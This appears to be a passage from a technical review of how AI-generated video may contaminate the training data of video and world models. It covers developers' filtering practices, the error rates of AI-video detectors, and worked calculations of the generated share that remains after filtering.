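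Training data affects how well models follow physics. Gu and colleagues take the upright wine as a sign that models imitate what they have seen, and Motamed and colleagues saw a model turn a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green. More suitable data helps. Wan 2.1's RBench score rose from 0.399 to 0.446 after further training on 200,000 robot clips, and *StrucPhysVideo* found that captions focused on physics improved two models more than raw captions did. If models copy what is common in their data, they could also copy common violations of physics, but none of these studies tested this by adding impossible clips to the training data.

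### From benchmark videos to posted ones

All of these benchmarks score videos that researchers generated themselves. To find out how many posted clips break physics, someone would have to rate a sample from the platforms.

Test results don't carry over to the videos people post, partly because the prompts differ. Researchers choose dominoes, melting ice and robot grippers because they are difficult. People post talking animals and scenery, which may involve less physical contact for a model to get wrong, or stunts and disasters, which may involve more.

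People who post generated videos also choose among their results. Raters in the PhysicsLENS study found at least some violation in 333 of 439 videos (76 percent). Suppose someone generates four versions of a clip and posts one without violations if there is one. If the errors were independent, all four would have violations about a third of the time ($0.76^4 \approx 0.33$). The true figure would probably be higher, because a prompt that produces a violation once is likely to produce one again. Faulty clips would be posted even more often if the person cares more about looks than physics, or finds the impossible version funnier.

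This selection can only remove errors that people notice. It may remove a video of a vanishing cup but miss one of a ball that falls at the wrong rate. Automatic selection doesn't reliably help. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) had three vision-language models choose the best of two, four or eight videos, and physics scores did not consistently improve when there were more videos to choose from.

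The videos people post may come from a better-than-average generator, at least among the six tested in the Physics-IQ audit. Grok Imagine, the largest service in the estimate by Coignion and colleagues, finished in the top two in that audit. No other benchmark described here reports testing it.

The scores from 2024 and early 2025 no longer reflect what generators can do, but the videos those models made are still online, and a crawl in 2026 can collect them along with the output of Seedance 2.5. Newer videos don't always follow physics better, either. Rädsch and colleagues ran the same tests on Sora 2 in October 2025 and April 2026, and it did notably worse the second time.

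## What developers of video and world models say they filter out

Four of six recent technical reports on video and world models describe some attempt to remove AI-generated clips before training. Alibaba's Wan team, in *Wan* (2025), and the *Kairos* team each trained a classifier to do this. The Qwen team writes in the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* that it keeps AI-generated images and videos out of its general data. Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, use a detector called OmniAID to prepare data for LingBot-Video, a video model for robotics.

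The other two reports are NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which presents Cosmos-Predict2.5, and *Cosmos 3* (2026). NVIDIA describes stricter and more elaborate curation than most, but does not list a filter for generated video among the steps.

| Model and source | Web sources | Filter for generated material | Tool | What happens to flagged material | Reason given |
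|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, *Wan* | Publicly accessible data, plus in-house copyrighted material | Yes, described for images | Classifier trained in-house | Removed | Under 10% generated images can degrade the model |
| Kairos, *Kairos* | Internet crawl and public datasets | Yes | ViT-Large classifier | Removed above a threshold, in some training stages | Artifacts, unrealistic dynamics, "misleading physical patterns" |
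| Qwen-RobotWorld, *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* | Internet images and video, for general data | Yes, for general data | Not named | Removed | Artifacts, physical inconsistencies, hidden biases |
| LingBot-Video, Ma and colleagues | Internet video, plus robot and first-person footage | Yes | OmniAID | Down-weighted | Listed among quality signals |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | Open internet platforms and proprietary datasets | None named; games, animation and cartoons excluded | Content-type classifier | Removed | Keeping the data close to the physical world |
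| Cosmos 3, *Cosmos 3* | Web-scale images and video | None named for video; synthetic images must look photorealistic | In-house vision-language models | Images below a threshold removed | Not stated |

### The 10 percent claim

The most alarming statement is in the Wan paper, which says that "even minimal contamination (< 10%)" by generated images can significantly degrade a model. The paper cites "empirical evidence" but gives no figures alongside the claim and names no study. It doesn't specify which generators made the images, whether the 10 percent is a share of the images or of all the training data, or what got worse. "Under 10 percent" is also a wide range. Generated material probably makes up a small share of most video crawls, so degradation at 1 percent would be much more worrying than degradation at 9 percent.

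The claim still deserves some weight, because Alibaba had the means to run the test and built a classifier, probably because it had seen the problem. But the claim is about still images. A still image can show a cup hovering over a counter, but not a cup that rises before the fingers close. The generated images probably damaged the look of the output (textures, faces, lighting) and not the motion, so the claim is very weak evidence that impossible motion harms a world model.

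The classifier may have the same limitation. The team describes it as a filter for contaminating images and does not say whether it also runs on video. If it checks video one frame at a time, it could detect an artificial texture but not bad timing. *Wan* also describes a motion filter that sorts videos into six grades, with higher grades for large, smooth, clean movement and lower ones for shaky cameras and crowded scenes. A video of a ball falling smoothly at the wrong rate would get a high grade. The team does down-weight static interviews and drone shots, sampling them less often, but it does so because they contain little motion.

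Cropping out watermarks could make the problem slightly worse. Some AI video services stamp a visible logo on their output, which makes a clip's origin easy to identify. The Wan pipeline detects watermarks and logos and crops them out during training, so if its classifier for AI-generated content misses a stamped clip, the model trains on the clip without the logo. In one of LingBot-Video's later training stages, by contrast, Ma and colleagues require general web videos to be free of watermarks, which would exclude stamped AI clips whether or not the rule was meant to.

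Wan's filtering also affects other teams' models, because some of them build on Wan. DreamZero, the robot policy described earlier, started from a version of Wan's trained network and so inherited whatever that network had learned about motion. LingBot-Video and Cosmos 3 reuse only the part that compresses video into a compact code, which captures a lot about how pixels fit together but presumably not much about how objects behave. A developer who starts from the full network also inherits the effects of Alibaba's filtering decisions, including any mistakes, and can't easily inspect the training data.

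### A worry about physics and a test for origin

Of these developers, only the Kairos and Qwen teams give physics as a reason for filtering. The Kairos developers worry that low-quality synthetic clips will bring in "unrealistic dynamics" and that corrupted ones "may teach incorrect dynamics". They trained a ViT-Large, a big image-recognition network, on their own collection of synthetic videos, and their pipeline drops clips that the network scores above a threshold.

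This is a test of where a clip came from, and the worry is about what happens in it. The two overlap only partly. The filter should delete a generated clip even if its physics is correct, but it keeps one with a floating cup if the clip looks enough like camera footage to score below the threshold. If generators improve their textures faster than their physics, more and more of the clips that get through will show false motion. (The developers half acknowledge the mismatch: they write that some synthetic videos may be useful in later stages "if validated", though they don't describe how they would validate them.)

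The collection of synthetic videos is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which generators it covers. The team applies the threshold in "relevant training stages" but does not list them. Most of the open-world video enters training in the first stage, so a filter applied only in later stages would miss it.

A fake clip that passes the filters may also get a misleading caption. When its tagging software labels a video as physics, the Kairos pipeline writes a caption that describes what is visible and explains the principles at work, such as gravity, friction or collision. This is sensible for real footage, but with an undetected fake, the captioning model could attach a correct account of gravity to a ball that isn't obeying it. That seems worse than a bland caption like "a ball falls", which the clip would otherwise have got.

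The computing required is not a good reason to leave such a filter out. After some optimisation, the Kairos team's frame-filtering software processed about 18,300 hours of video a day on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards. At that rate, ten machines would process 5 million hours in under a month. Developers already caption their clips, which takes about four times as long.

The Qwen team calls its exclusion of AI-made material a "conservative stance", but the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* does not explain how the team recognises such material. It could have used a detector, relied on labels, or picked trusted sources, and these methods would miss very different amounts. The policy also covers only the general material, which makes up 30 percent of the 8.6 million video-text pairs, or about 2.6 million.

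Most of the rest comes from named collections, such as EPIC-Kitchens (first-person kitchen footage) and DROID (recordings of a robot arm). Developers know what these collections contain and who held the camera or ran the robot. This knowledge protects better than any classifier because it doesn't depend on how convincing fakes become. The age of its datasets gave Meta's V-JEPA 2 similar protection, apparently without anyone planning it. Neither protection applies to a fresh crawl of the open web, which developers turn to when they run out of footage with a known history.

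### Sampling suspect clips less often

Of the four, only Ma and colleagues describe down-weighting. Their software gives every image and video a profile covering its format, content, motion, camera work and quality. The quality part includes OmniAID's estimate of how likely the sample is to be AI-generated, which the team uses to "detect and down-weight generated imagery".

The effect depends on two numbers that the team doesn't give: the fraction $r$ of generated clips that the detector catches, and the rate $w$ at which training samples a caught clip, compared with an ordinary one. If the detector never flags real footage, the selection formula used earlier for feeds and crawls gives the generated share of what the model trains on, with

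$$k = 1 - r(1 - w)$$

Suppose 10 percent of the clips are generated and the detector catches 80 percent of those. Sampling the caught clips a quarter as often reduces the generated share to 4.3 percent, while deleting them ($w = 0$) reduces it to 2.2 percent. Down-weighting therefore leaves about twice as much contamination as deletion, and no choice of $w$ removes the clips that the detector misses.

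Detectors sometimes flag real footage by mistake. Down-weighting a flagged clip does less harm in these cases than deleting it, because the clip is still used occasionally in training. The difference hardly matters when a developer has billions of web clips to choose from, but it matters a lot for robot footage.

LingBot-Video trains in five stages, and Ma and colleagues list the filters for each, including resolution, visual appeal, motion and sharpness. They don't list a limit on the OmniAID score, though they may well apply the score earlier, when they first prepare the data. The second stage adds over 70,000 hours of robot, navigation and first-person video. In the fourth stage, the team filters general web videos strictly but gives these scarcer sources "only minimal filtering", so that the model trains on as much of them as possible.

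That trade-off is reasonable if the footage really came from robots and head-mounted cameras, but it's also the weakest point in the plan. A generated clip of a gripper lifting a cup would damage a robot's model of contact more than a generated landscape would, and it would face the lightest checks if it entered through an open-source robot collection.

Another part of the plan could either increase or reduce the model's exposure to physically impossible clips. After the first two stages, the team measures the model's training loss for each category of object and action. In later stages, it uses these results to give more weight to rare or difficult categories, especially those involving manipulation and physical contact. A category full of clips with impossible motion might be hard to predict, in which case it would be sampled more often because of its faults. But generated clips may also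 be smoother and more uniform than real ones, which would make their categories easier to predict and reduce their weight. Because the adjustment applies to whole categories and not single clips, a few generated clips among thousands of real videos would have little effect on it.

Besides filtering its data, the team trains LingBot-Video further after pretraining, using a reward system that scores physical plausibility and task completion as well as appearance. This could correct some learned errors, whatever their source, as long as the reward model can detect them.

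### NVIDIA's stricter filters

For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of raw video into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 4 percent of them, or roughly 200 million. The pipeline for the previous model, Cosmos-Predict1, had kept 30 percent. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes filters for visual appeal, motion, on-screen text, technical distortion and editing faults such as a video playing inside another video. A vision-language model checks the remaining clips last because it needs the most compute.

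Next, a classifier sorts the remaining video by type of content, and NVIDIA drops any that shows "physically unrealistic phenomena". NVIDIA's examples are video games, synthetic patterns, animations and cartoons. This is the right aim for a world model, and it is the closest NVIDIA's description comes to a rule against generated video. But because the classifier sorts by content, it would presumably group a realistic generated video of a kitchen with other kitchen videos.

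A survival rate of 4 percent sounds reassuring, but filtering, like a platform's recommendations, can raise the generated share. If $p$ is that share before filtering, $q$ the fraction of generated clips that pass and $Q$ the fraction of all clips that pass, the share afterwards is

$$s = p \times \frac{q}{Q}$$

If generated clips start at 2 percent of the data and pass the filter at the overall rate of 4 percent, their share stays at 2 percent. If 20 percent of them pass, because they are sharp, steady and well lit, their share rises to 10 percent. A stricter filter can raise the share more than a looser one. Under the old pipeline, with $Q$ at 30 percent, the share could not have exceeded 6.7 percent even if every generated clip had passed.

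This shows what is possible and is not an estimate. NVIDIA published the figures in 2025, so much of the footage was probably made before generated video became common, and its filters for editing faults and near-duplicates would catch some of the worst material. Still, keeping only 4 percent of the footage does not by itself show how contaminated the kept footage is.

NVIDIA also built special collections for five subjects, including robotics and physics. For these it used fewer filters, with adjusted settings, and left out the vision-language check. The physics collection follows a list of visible phenomena such as shattering glass, colliding balls and flowing water. These subjects are popular with people who make AI videos, and generators get them wrong, so it is odd that NVIDIA left out its most precise filter here.

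Some robots in the robotics collection move very slowly, so NVIDIA sped up their videos to give the datasets a consistent pace. Playing a video at $c$ times its normal speed multiplies every apparent acceleration by $c^2$. At double speed, a dropped block seems to fall under four times normal gravity. Speeding up the videos may still be worthwhile, because robots working at a table don't drop things often and the arms' own movements may be more useful to the model at a normal pace. But the sped-up clips train the model on the wrong rate of fall, and any detector of AI-generated video should pass them because the footage is real.

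For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA went from 3 billion raw videos to 347.7 million clips. These numbers don't show what share of the video was kept, because one video can yield many clips. Each clip gets three quality scores and about 100 yes-or-no tags for artifacts. *Cosmos 3* gives six of the tags as examples. NVIDIA rejects clips with split screens, rotated pictures or static video, while clips with text overlays, motion blur or compression noise are tagged but stay in the pretraining data. None of the six tags is about AI generation, but one of the more than 90 others could be, and companies have commercial reasons to be vague about how they choose their data. NVIDIA may therefore have a filter for AI-generated video that it hasn't described.

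NVIDIA's treatment of still images is clearer, and it differs sharply from Wan's. NVIDIA allows synthetic images into pretraining if they score high enough for photorealism, a requirement it waives for images meant to teach the model to draw text. In the next stage of training, 36 percent of the images are synthetic. NVIDIA selected these by "careful rejection sampling", which suggests that it generated many and kept the best, though it doesn't name their source.

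If the synthetic images did come from generators, NVIDIA's results are hard to reconcile with Wan's claim that less than 10 percent can do significant harm. When NVIDIA wrote its report, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranked a version of Cosmos 3 as the best open-source text-to-image model, and that version had been trained further on a mixture that again included synthetic images. The most likely explanation is that how images are selected matters more than where they come from. Wan's team was worried about images that nobody had chosen, while NVIDIA picked its images to fill gaps. Generators may also have improved between Wan and Cosmos 3. Either way, Wan's figure shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

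If anyone applies a photorealism threshold to video, it will keep the most convincing fakes, which may still have poor physics. In the Physics-IQ tests, the most realistic-looking of the eight generators had the worst physics score. For motion, NVIDIA relies mainly on simulators and deliberately adds their output to its training mixture.

NVIDIA has also collected the data it would need to build a filter that checks a video's physics directly. Cosmos 3 includes a component that answers questions about videos. Its training data includes 13,500 human judgements of about 1,000 generated videos, on qualities such as geometry, stability and plausible motion, and another 3,400 videos rated from 1 to 5 for how well they obey physical laws. Impossible clips are useful in this data because they are labelled as faulty. A model that can recognise these faults could screen web clips for false motion,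 whether it came from AI generation, reversed footage or bad editing. NVIDIA's description of its video filters doesn't mention using the component this way, and the poor performance of AI judges on single videos may be a good reason not to.

### The missing number

None of the four teams that screen for generated material reports what share of its data the filter caught. The Wan team reports that its first round of filters removed about half of the data, but that round also covered blur, exposure, text, nudity, length and resolution, so the share removed as generated images is unknown. The Kairos team describes a filter that scores the hundreds of millions of clips cut from its crawl, so it could presumably calculate the share quickly.

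The raw count would need a correction, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a detector catches a fraction $r$ of generated clips and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of real ones, and it flags a share $m$ of the whole crawl, then the true generated share is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

If a detector flagged 6 percent of all clips, caught 80 percent of generated clips and wrongly flagged 3 percent of real ones, the true share of generated clips would be 3.9 percent. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of real clips, the true share would be only 1.3 percent. A developer would therefore have to publish the detector's error rates, measured on clips from its own crawl, along with the count of flagged clips.

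The figure would also show how much a developer gives up by filtering aggressively, which may be less than it seems. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a video generator trained on fewer than 10 million clips that scored 83.76 percent on VBench, a general test of video quality, beating the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. VBench isn't a physics test, and a world model for robots may well need more varied clips. But if a good generator can be trained on so few, a team with 200 million clips can discard every one that looks doubtful, including a fair number of real ones, and still have enough.

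## How detectors and physics filters work, and how often they fail

Detectors' error rates vary widely in published tests. One detector from October 2026 catches about 92 percent of clips from Google's Veo 3.1 but only about half from OpenAI's Sora 2.

### Classifiers trained on labelled clips

Most detectors are classifiers trained on clips labelled as real or generated. The network gives each clip a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a clip counts as generated. The network usually receives very little of each clip, often eight frames or fewer, shrunk to 224 or 256 pixels square.

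A detector learns mostly to recognize traces of the generation process. Many generators build a frame by enlarging a smaller, compressed version, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. Other traces appear in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine repeating patterns. In *Video as Natural Augmentation*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found periodic grids in the spectra of generated images and different anomalies in those of generated videos.

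These traces differ from one generator to the next, so a detector can do well on familiar generators and badly on new ones. Brokman, Rachmil and colleagues measured this in *Training-free Detection of Text-to-video Generations via Over-coherence* by training a simple classifier on one generator's clips, then adding clips from other generators in order of release. Accuracy was typically above 90 percent on generators already in the training set and between about 50 and 80 percent on later ones. Adding more generators didn't reliably close the gap. This is a problem for anyone filtering newly crawled video, which will usually include clips from generators newer than the detector.

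In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a trained detector to see why detectors struggle with new generators. They froze the detector and trained a small classifier on its internal features, using just five clips from each of ten generators. The classifier identified the right generator 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The detector had evidently learned a lot about individual generators, which doesn't help with a new one.

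Their method, FORGE, tries to discourage this. During training, it disturbs the patches of video that reveal the most about the generator but matter least to the real-or-fake decision. The add-on's accuracy fell to 43.4 percent, and the share of clips from unfamiliar generators that the detector caught rose by around ten percentage points.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar generators

In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 33 detectors on AIGVDBench, their benchmark with clips from 31 generators. They trained 22 of the detectors on clips from one generator, Open-Sora 2.0, and tested them on clips from the others. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random generated clip as more likely to be generated than a random real one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

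Most of the 22 detectors scored very close to 1 on Open-Sora itself. On 11 mostly commercial generators, their averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. The best, Effort, adapts a large pretrained image model while keeping most of its existing knowledge intact.

Some results were far worse than guessing. On clips from Jimeng, a ByteDance generator, a detector called NPR had an AUC of 0.18. Given a real clip and a Jimeng clip, it scored the real one as more likely to be AI-generated about four times out of five. Filtering a crawl with NPR would probably raise the share of Jimeng clips.

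AIGVDBench leaves out Sora 2 and Veo 3. Its results on commercial generators may also overstate how well some detectors work, because the real and generated clips in that part of the benchmark show different subjects, and a detector can use such differences to tell them apart.

Zhou and colleagues included Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 in their study. They trained nine detectors on clips from the same ten generators and tested them on 29 other sets of clips. FORGE had the highest average accuracy, at 93.9 percent. Its accuracy was 91.9 percent on the 18 sets from generator families absent from its training data.

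The detectors did badly on Sora 2, which their average scores don't show. None of the nine scored above 76.3 percent, and one scored exactly 50. FORGE scored 75.2 percent on Sora 2 and 95.2 percent on Veo 3.1. The two generators came out within weeks of each other, so age doesn't explain the difference.

Nearly all of FORGE's errors on Sora 2 were generated clips it failed to flag. Zhou and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of generated clips caught with the share of flags that are correct. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that FORGE caught about 52 percent of the Sora 2 clips and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the real ones. For Veo 3.1, the figures are about 92 and 1 percent. A developer could lower the flagging threshold to catch more Sora 2 clips, but would also discard more real footage.

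No detector was best on every generator. On Qingying, a Chinese generator, FORGE scored 76.3 percent and an older detector, UNITE, scored 92.0 percent. Combining detectors might therefore help with some generators, but it would probably help less with Sora 2, because all nine detectors did poorly on it.

### Image detectors on video

Developers often screen video with tools built for still images, because a video is a sequence of frames and image detectors are more mature. Li and colleagues found that this works badly. They tested seven published image detectors, one of them in two versions, on four image benchmarks and four video benchmarks. Average accuracy was 75 to 91 percent on images but only 51 to 72 percent on video.

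Much of the drop comes from ordinary video processing. Compression and motion blur remove the fine detail that many image detectors use to find traces of generation. Most video also uses a narrower range of brightness values than still images do, and platforms often compress it again. These changes affect both real and generated clips and make them harder to tell apart.

A detector trained on images averaged 68.4 percent on video. Artificially degrading the training images to imitate the damage raised that to only 73.5 percent at best, and adding more still images lowered the average. Adding 140,000 real and generated videos to the training set raised it to 89.8 percent, and also changing the training objective raised it to 90.4 percent.

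Results for Effort in two studies also suggest that training data matters at least as much as the detector's design, though the studies used different measures. The published version, trained on images, averaged 69.5 percent accuracy on video in tests by Li and colleagues. A version trained on video was the best detector on commercial generators in AIGVDBench.

The LingBot-Video team down-weights suspect clips using OmniAID, an image detector that Li and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that OmniAID works as well on video as on images, but they don't show its error rate. The Kairos classifier is also an image network, but its makers trained it on synthetic videos, so it should have less trouble with video.

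### After recompression

A clip in a crawl has usually been compressed several times, first when the generator exported it, then when a platform processed it and perhaps again when someone reposted it. In many image datasets, the real pictures are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, so a detector can score well on them by recognising the file format, then fail on clips that have been recompressed.

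Li and colleagues checked for this by saving the generated PNG images as JPEGs at quality 96, a change few people would notice. One detector's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 50.2 percent, and another's fell from 88.4 to 53.1 percent. The accuracy of a detector they had trained on both images and video fell only from 87.3 to 86.3 percent.

The equivalent shortcut seems weaker for video. Ma and colleagues trained four AIGVDBench detectors on real clips in one video format and generated clips in another. Accuracy hardly changed when the real test clips switched format. They didn't test heavier compression, though.

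Zhou and colleagues re-encoded real and generated clips from five test sets with H.264, a standard video format, at three compression strengths. FORGE's average AUC was 0.901 at the lightest setting and 0.877 at the heaviest. Its AUC stayed above 0.92 at all three strengths on four of the sets, but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on the fifth, which came from the generator MuSeV. The test sets did not include Sora 2 or Veo 3.1, and one pass of compression is milder than what a clip goes through when it is copied many times.

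### Tests that need no generated examples

One way to keep detectors from learning the artifacts of particular generators is to avoid training them on generated video. Several recent methods use a pretrained image model without further training and look for statistical anomalies.

Brokman and colleagues look for excessive smoothness. Video generators work hard to keep frames consistent, and sometimes they overdo it, producing short stretches in which consecutive frames are almost identical. The method takes 16 frames and turns each into a list of numbers with CLIP, a widely used image model. It then computes the similarity between each frame and the next, $s_{i,i+1}$, where 1 means identical. The clip's score is

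$$S = \begin{cases} \max_i s_{i,i+1} & \text{if that maximum is above } T \\ \min_i s_{i,i+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $T$ set above 0.99. A single burst of near-identical frames is enough to make a clip suspicious, and without one, the clip has to be unusually smooth throughout.

The method's AUC was 0.838 on one group of datasets and 0.783 on another, which is better than other training-free methods but well short of what a filter needs. It also looks risky for robot data. A fixed camera filming a slow arm at a table produces many nearly identical consecutive frames, so real robot footage may score as suspiciously smooth.

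STALL, a method from Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, asks how typical a clip is of real video. It has two parts:

1. The method converts each frame to a list of numbers and estimates how probable that list is, given a collection of real videos.
2. It does the same for the change from each frame to the next, after scaling every change to the same length.

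STALL keeps the highest frame probability and the lowest probability of a change, converts each to a percentile among the real videos, and averages the two. A low average suggests the clip is generated. STALL's AUC was 0.81 on clips from the original Sora, 0.78 on Pika and 0.93 on VideoCrafter2.

STALL has a practical advantage for cleaning data because its only reference is real video. A developer could calibrate it on trusted footage of kitchens or robot arms and set the threshold to flag, say, 5 percent of that footage. But STALL might mistake a rare real event, such as a glass shattering, for generated video because it looks improbable. And because the second part discards the size of each change, it would probably have difficulty noticing a ball that falls along the right path at the wrong speed.

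### Physics-driven statistics

Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, start from an equation used in fluid mechanics. Let $p(x,t)$ be the probability density of frame $x$ at time $t$ in natural video. Probability can move around but can't appear or disappear, so it obeys the continuity equation

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} + \nabla_x \cdot (p\,v) = 0$$

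where $v$ is the velocity at which the probability flows. Dividing by $p$ and dropping a term that the researchers assume to be small leaves $v \cdot \nabla_x \log p \approx -\partial_t \log p$. Many different flows $v$ would satisfy this, so they work with the quantity that multiplies $v$ to give 1. They call it the normalized spatiotemporal gradient:

$$g(x,t) = \frac{\nabla_x \log p(x,t)}{-\partial_t \log p(x,t) + \lambda}$$

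The numerator is the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the frame's probability. The denominator is the rate at which the frame's log-probability falls over time, plus a small constant $\lambda$ that prevents division by zero.

Nobody knows $p$ for real video, but a diffusion model learns the top of the fraction as a by-product of learning to remove noise. If $s_\theta(x_t)$ is the model's estimate for frame $x_t$, and probability stays roughly constant along the path of a moving object, then

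$$g(x,t) \approx \frac{s_\theta(x_t)}{s_\theta(x_t) \cdot \dfrac{x_{t+\Delta t} - x_t}{\Delta t} + \lambda}$$

The full detector, NSG-VD, computes $g$ for every frame of a clip and measures how far the results are from those for a set of real clips. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the clip as generated. The distance measure needs training on real and generated clips.

The physics here concerns probability, and the equations contain no mass, gravity or contact. Zhang and colleagues note that the continuity equation holds for any probability density that changes over time, so a floating cup doesn't violate it. The detector picks up unusual values of $g$, which generated clips tend to have, whatever the reason.

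The reason seems to have more to do with appearance than with motion. The numerator, which depends on single frames, caught 88.0 percent of generated clips alone, as many as the full method. The part that measures change over time caught 60.4 percent alone. Combining the two helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The reported accuracies imply that the share of real clips wrongly flagged fell from about 22 percent to about 5 percent.

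When trained on clips from the generator Pika, NSG-VD caught more generated clips than four older detectors. It caught 78.6 percent of clips from the original Sora, while the next best detector caught 48.2 percent. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on clips from another generator, SEINE, it caught 97.1 percent of generated clips on average but wrongly flagged about 25 percent of real ones. The test generators date from 2024 or earlier, so performance on current ones is unknown.

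D3, a training-free detector, comes closer to ordinary mechanics because it measures how the change between frames itself changes, a rough counterpart of acceleration. Ben Hayun and colleagues tested one version of it and got an AUC of 0.83 on Pika but 0.15 on a generator called Text2Video, whose clips usually scored as more natural than real ones. D3 was also the detector that scored exactly 50 percent on Sora 2.

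### Asking a vision-language model

A developer can also show frames to a vision-language model and ask whether they are real. This needs no training, and the model can explain its answer. For AIGVDBench, Ma and colleagues prompted 11 open models to answer only "REAL" or "FAKE".

Ten of the 11 models were right between 39 and 58 percent of the time on the mostly commercial generators. One scored exactly 50 percent on every generator, as a model would if it always gave the same answer. DeepSeek-VL2 reached 75.4 percent on the mostly commercial generators but only 51.5 percent on the open-source ones, so it's hard to know what it was responding to. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

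### Provenance marks

The methods above try to infer where a clip came from, whereas provenance marks record it. C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, with details such as which tool made it. Google's SynthID alters the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can read.

A valid mark is much better evidence that a video is AI-generated than a classifier's score, and filtering by marks should remove almost no real footage. But a missing mark is only weak evidence that a video is real. Anyone can run an open-weight generator without adding a mark, and a C2PA record disappears when a platform or an editing tool drops the metadata. SynthID is designed to survive cropping and compression, but it only identifies output from generators that use it, and a developer needs access to the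 software that reads it.

Cutting a video into single shots and re-encoding them can discard the C2PA record, so a developer who wants to use these records should check the original file before processing it. A platform's own "AI-generated" label isn't in the video file at all and has to be collected from the post. In the AI Forensics test described earlier, about half of the AI content on TikTok had a label.

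### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a crawl has 100,000 generated clips and 900,000 real ones, so 10 percent are generated. A detector that catches 90 percent of the generated clips misses 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the real clips, the developer discards 45,000 of them and keeps 855,000. Generated clips then make up 10,000 of the remaining 865,000, or 1.2 percent.

A detector that catches only 60 percent, with the same rate of false alarms, leaves 40,000 generated clips out of 895,000, or 4.5 percent. The developer discards 45,000 real clips in both cases, so the weaker detector costs just as much real footage and leaves almost four times the contamination. In general, if $p$ is the generated share before filtering, $r$ the fraction of generated clips caught and $f$ the fraction of real clips wrongly flagged, the share afterwards is

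$$s = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to the same million clips, using the error rates worked out above.

| Filter | Generated clips caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Real clips discarded | Generated share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger detector in the example | 90% | 5% | 45,000 | 1.2% |
| Weaker detector in the example | 60% | 5% | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| FORGE, if every generated clip came from Veo 3.1 | 92% | 1% | 12,000 | 0.9% |
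| FORGE, if every generated clip came from Sora 2 | 52% | 2% | 18,000 | 5.1% |
| NSG-VD trained on Pika | 88% | 5% | 46,000 | 1.4% |
| NSG-VD trained on SEINE | 97% | 25% | 225,000 | 0.4% |

The option in the last row looks best on contamination, but it discards a quarter of the real footage, which would be too much to lose from scarce robot recordings. All of these rates come from curated benchmark footage, and false alarms could be more common in a web crawl.

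Filtering also changes the mix of generators among the remaining generated clips. If half of the generated clips came from Veo 3.1 and half from Sora 2, FORGE would leave about 4,000 Veo 3.1 clips and 24,000 Sora 2 clips. Sora 2's share would rise from 50 to 85 percent, and the errors in the generated clips used for training would be mainly those typical of Sora 2.

When few clips are generated, most of the clips a filter removes are real. If only 2 percent of the million clips were generated, the stronger detector would remove 18,000 generated clips and 49,000 real ones. This would reduce the generated share to 0.2 percent, but nearly three-quarters of the discarded clips would be real.

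Labels are useful as a first filter. If accurate labels covered half of the 100,000 generated clips, removing those clips would cut the generated share of the dataset to 5.3 percent without losing any real footage. Running the weaker detector on the rest would then cut that share to 2.3 percent, if the detector caught unlabeled clips as often as labeled ones.

### Origin and plausibility

As with the Kairos filter, testing where a clip came from only partly tests its physics, and some of the methods above can't detect false motion at all. The detector that reached 90.4 percent on video uses only one frame from the middle of each clip, and a single frame can't show whether a cup moved before the fingers closed on it. The smoothness score of Brokman and colleagues uses the similarity between neighbouring frames, so a clip of spilled milk gets the same score when it is played backwards.

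The clips that pass a detector are the ones it scores as most like camera footage, and they aren't necessarily the most realistic. Ma and colleagues trained three detectors on one generator after another and found that clips from higher-quality generators weren't consistently harder to catch. The hardest clips, on average, were those that a generator had made by reworking a real video. Such clips may keep much of the original motion, in which case some of the contamination that detectors miss would do little harm. But detectors could also miss a convincing kitchen scene with a floating cup, and the score wouldn't distinguish it from a harmless clip.

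Filtering for physics directly would avoid this problem, but the AI judges described earlier aren't accurate enough. The best judge Yoo and colleagues tested was right about 60 percent of the time. Suppose 5 percent of a million clips show something impossible, and a judge classifies 60 percent of both the possible and impossible clips correctly. It would remove 30,000 of the 50,000 impossible clips along with 380,000 possible ones, and the share of impossible clips would fall only from 5 to 3.4 percent.

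These studies score detectors, including the methods with physics in the title, on whether they separate generated clips from real ones. None reports testing a physics filter for cleaning training data. Such a test would have to filter a corpus, train one video model on the filtered version and another on an equally large random sample, and compare how well the two models' videos obey physics. Detection accuracy might not predict the result, because a filter with mediocre accuracy could help if it removed the clips most harmful to training, and an excellent detector of generated video might make no difference.

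## Theory and training experiments on mixing generated and real data

Every filter lets some generated clips through, and their effect depends on how a model learns from them. For a simple enough scene, that effect can be calculated with arithmetic.

### A ball that sometimes hovers

Suppose a training set contains thousands of clips in which someone lets go of a ball. After half a second, a real ball has fallen

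$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.81 \times 0.5^2 \approx 1.23 \text{ m}$$

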